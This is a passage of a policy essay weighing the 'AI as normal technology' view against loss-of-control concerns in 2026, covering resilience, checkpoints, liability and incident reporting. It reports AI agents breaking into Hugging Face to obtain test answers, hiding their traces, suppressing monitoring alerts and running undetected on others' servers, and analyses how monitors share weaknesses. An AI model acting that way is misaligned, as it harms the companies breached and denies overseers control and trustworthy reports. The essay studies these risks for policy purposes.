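Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations take years to change how they work. Electricity did little to raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, when factory owners rearranged whole plants around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because every round of learning on real roads puts people at risk. If AI enters consequential work at a similar pace, regulators will have time to notice problems and respond.

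The economic record so far supports those who see AI as an ordinary technology. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), but accepts that AI has changed the labour market slowly, citing unemployment below 5% and average growth. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel finds people's use of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

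But slow adoption only protects people from harms that depend on adoption. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and no customer had to use them first. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The events of 2026 undermined this premise more than any of their others.

Their second claim is that a company can control an AI system without trusting the model to make every safety decision or having a person approve each of its actions. The company can audit and monitor the system, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and apply the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. These measures aim to stop a capable system from acquiring power, so that its goals matter less. Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*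 (2026), takes its title from this distinction between capability and power.

They illustrate this with a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. OpenAI's models behaved much like this robot when they broke into another company to get the answers to a test. But OpenAI's staff had let training continue despite warning signs two months earlier. The company had methods of control but didn't use them well enough.

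### What the authors changed after the escapes

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI would progress, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking.

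They still see the incidents mainly as security failures, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. But they don't consider the control of more capable agents a solved problem. They want more research on it, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. They expect extra money to achieve more in this work than in alignment research. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

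They think continuity, the idea that dangerous behaviour will show itself while it is still fairly harmless, has held up. In their view, the agents were far from causing serious harm, hid their traces badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. That is a fair description of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its traces well would have gone unnoticed. Outsiders uncovered the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened, and some of OpenAI's agents were later able to suppress monitoring alerts. Continuity is therefore less reassuring as models become harder to monitor.

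The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This weakens the prediction about persuasion without quite refuting it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests based on donations, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

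In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan added an important condition, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly transform the economy. With this condition, the framework offers only a weak argument against rules meant for the discontinuity itself, such as California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement.

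### Acting without reliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", by which they mean that we don't know whether the risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and later measurements resolved the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that asking experts for a number can establish the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer estimates the probability of a car accident from similar past accidents, and a poker player calculates odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a comparable record nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds, arguing that a liberal state should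 not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are unreliable, but a government that refuses to make one still acts as if it had. In the calculation above, for instance, choosing the fraud programme makes sense only if the probability of disaster is below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their scenario as the median outcome, which gives little information about the worst cases. Someone could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology, put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and want strict rules for that reason.

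### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand shocks and limit the damage. Many resilience measures, such as early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and better defences for critical infrastructure, should help however AI develops. Others, such as releasing powerful models openly, are riskier. Open release would spread power and help defenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

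Proponents of regulating AI as an ordinary technology oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. They argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect all their users. The July attack on Hugging Face offers some support for wide access. The company said it had no choice but to use a Chinese model during the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026). A policy that kept foreign models out of the United States could have left the company worse off.

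Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
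- It bypasses normal government, for example through emergency powers.

The more of these criteria apply, the stronger the justification should be. The federal bill to ban superintelligence clearly restricts development before the feared harm occurs, but it would go through Congress in the normal way. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger. The company that built a chatbot is at most indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses it, but the company running a test is the obvious party to regulate when a model escapes from the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan developed these criteria for misuse, and they are weaker objections to rules on loss of control.

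Resilience has two other weaknesses. Its proponents expected AI to help defenders find software flaws more than attackers, but by September 2026 they thought it plausible that agents would upset this balance. Resilience also includes making harm less likely, but much of its value lies in recovery, as when a hospital restores its records after an attack. Recovery would be impossible after a permanent loss of control.

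Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. Their policy therefore has a practical problem too, since it works only if governments become much better at ordinary administration.

### Whether people would have time to intervene

A related argument holds that a catastrophe would need so many steps that people would see it coming. Swoboda and colleagues count this "checkpoints" argument among the three most popular objections to concern about AI and extinction. In reply to the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and networks. A hostile system could do without people only after they had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step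 would give them a chance to stop. Until that automation was complete, Richards and colleagues reasoned, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it needed people.

AI systems still depend physically on people in late 2026, since nobody has automated that whole supply chain. This dependence makes sudden extinction less plausible, but it does much less to rule out loss of control, because a system could need people alive without having to obey them. The copied model in the invented case, for example, could run on servers whose owners kept paying for electricity without knowing what they were hosting.

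People also have to recognise a checkpoint and be willing to stop there. In passive loss of control they pass each one deliberately, because automating the next task saves money. Counting checkpoints can also give false comfort if they share a weakness. Suppose a dangerous system has to pass five of them, and people would stop it at each with a probability of 70%. If the checks are independent, the chance that it passes all five is:

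0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

But if there is a 10% chance that the system can hide from every check, the total is about:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024 ≈ 10.2%

Almost all of the risk then comes from the shared weakness, and adding a sixth check of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Richards and colleagues also argued, much like Lazar and colleagues, that most researchers did not act as if they believed in the danger. The argument was stronger in 2023 than after September 2026, when the heads of leading laboratories called for a slowdown.

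### Newport's objection to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026) rejects the idea that superintelligence is approaching. He argues that nobody knows how to build it, that it may not be possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that models will design better versions of themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

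An old idea can still be true. Training has also repeatedly produced abilities that developers did not know how to design. By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades, and at the leading laboratories they wrote most of the code and did a growing share of the research. This progress makes it much harder to claim that many fundamental inventions are still missing. It doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, and no laboratory has announced that AI has taken over its research entirely.

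Newport's view of the Hugging Face hack doesn't depend on this forecast. Newport compares the test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. Newport expects such recklessness to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wants governments to intervene because the laboratories seem incapable of reforming themselves. So even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support rules on testing and containment. Newport's argument mainly counts against laws that assume superintelligence is coming. And if nobody can build superintelligence, a permanent ban on it would do little harm, unless a vague definition accidentally covered ordinary products.

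### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, objects to the priority of superintelligence without denying long-term danger. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take risks seriously over every period but reject artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of AI policy. They object that:

- treating the technology as inevitable turns a political choice into a fact that everyone else has to accept
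- multiplying a guessed probability by countless future lives makes any present concern look trivial
- such calculations seem neutral but leave out rights and dignity, which have no natural number

Loi and colleagues also think these methods may neglect dangers with long causal chains, though they acknowledge that this suspected bias needs empirical research. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat.

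Their second objection is strong against policies justified by trillions of hypothetical lives, but the laws on frontier models don't need that argument. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, and the EU's Code requires an assessment without assuming that general intelligence will arrive. Loi and colleagues also argued that companies like to discuss existential risk because it has no near-term financial consequences for them. That has become less true since the Hugging Face hack, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and government investigations.

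They propose to begin with rights and affected communities, using tools such as assessments of an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, while also installing "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". This is compatible with most existing requirements for frontier models. It conflicts with putting loss of control ahead of every other concern, which neither the EU nor California has done.

### Which measures serve which purpose

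Much of the common ground lies in particular measures. The table sorts eight of them by what they can do.

| Measure | Against loss of control | Against discrimination and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals escapes and near misses | Reveals biased decisions and new kinds of scam |
| Independent audits | Test containment, monitoring and shutdown | Test whether a tool treats groups differently |
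| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff report a hidden escape | Helps staff report a bias their employer ignores |
| Liability | Makes careless testing expensive | Makes unlawful decisions expensive |
| Compute thresholds | Single out the most capable models | Do little, as small models also discriminate |
| Development pauses | Give safety research time | Do little, as existing systems stay in use |
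| Bias audits | Do little | Compare outcomes between groups |
| Anti-fraud duties | Help slightly, as identity checks also hinder a model from renting servers | Make it harder to reach victims or move their money |

Some measures that serve one aim can harm the other. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing models openly, which might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

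The first four measures can serve both aims, but legislators often write them for only one. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover catastrophic risk, so an engineer who discovers that a model marks down disabled applicants must rely on other laws for protection. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026) argues that auditors need full access both in the laboratory and after release, because models often behave differently with real-world data. An auditor confined to the laboratory might find a way for a model to escape but would miss a bias that appears only with a particular employer's applicants.

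Liability works for both kinds of harm when a court can identify who was responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up building the company's defence. The same applies to an employer who blames "the algorithm" for rejecting a job applicant. But liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, so a $10 billion company faces the same maximum loss from a disaster costing $20 billion as from one costing $1 trillion.

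### Incident reporting in detail

Incident reporting looks like the easiest measure to share. After the Hugging Face hack, Helen Toner of CSET called on OpenAI to publish far more detail so that others could learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss of control and asked what standards disclosure should follow. A single public office could collect such reports alongside reports of discrimination and fraud.

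The difficulty begins with what triggers a report. An escape is an event that a developer can usually date from its logs, so a deadline such as 15 days after discovery makes sense. A biased hiring tool may never produce an event of this kind. Suppose it passes 20% of applicants from one group and 16% of equally qualified applicants from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the employer would need this many applicants in each group:

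n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

A small employer might not see that many in ten years. If the law requires reports only after someone discovers an incident, the office will therefore learn of many escapes but miss most discrimination. To find the discrimination, it would have to collect and combine regular figures from every employer using the tool, including those that don't suspect a problem. The office would learn almost nothing about escapes from these figures.

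The two purposes also require different people to report, because the developer has the logs of a model's escape, while employers know which applicants they rejected. If only developers have to report, the office will mostly receive reports about models. Extending the duty to every business that uses AI will require thousands of companies to file, and urgent reports may be delayed.

Secrecy creates a more direct conflict. A report on an escape may describe an unrepaired security flaw, so publishing it could help attackers. Companies may also be franker if the report stays confidential. But rejected applicants can't challenge a tool unless they learn that it may be biased. The office could publish reports on discrimination and delay those on security, but it would need a rule for incidents that involve both, such as an agent that breaks into a recruitment database and alters applicants' scores.

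Part of the form could be the same for everyone and, following Nguyen and colleagues, cover who configured the system, what access they gave it and what managers knew beforehand. The office would still have to decide how many of its staff should be engineers who can read an agent's logs and how many should be statisticians who can compare rejection rates.
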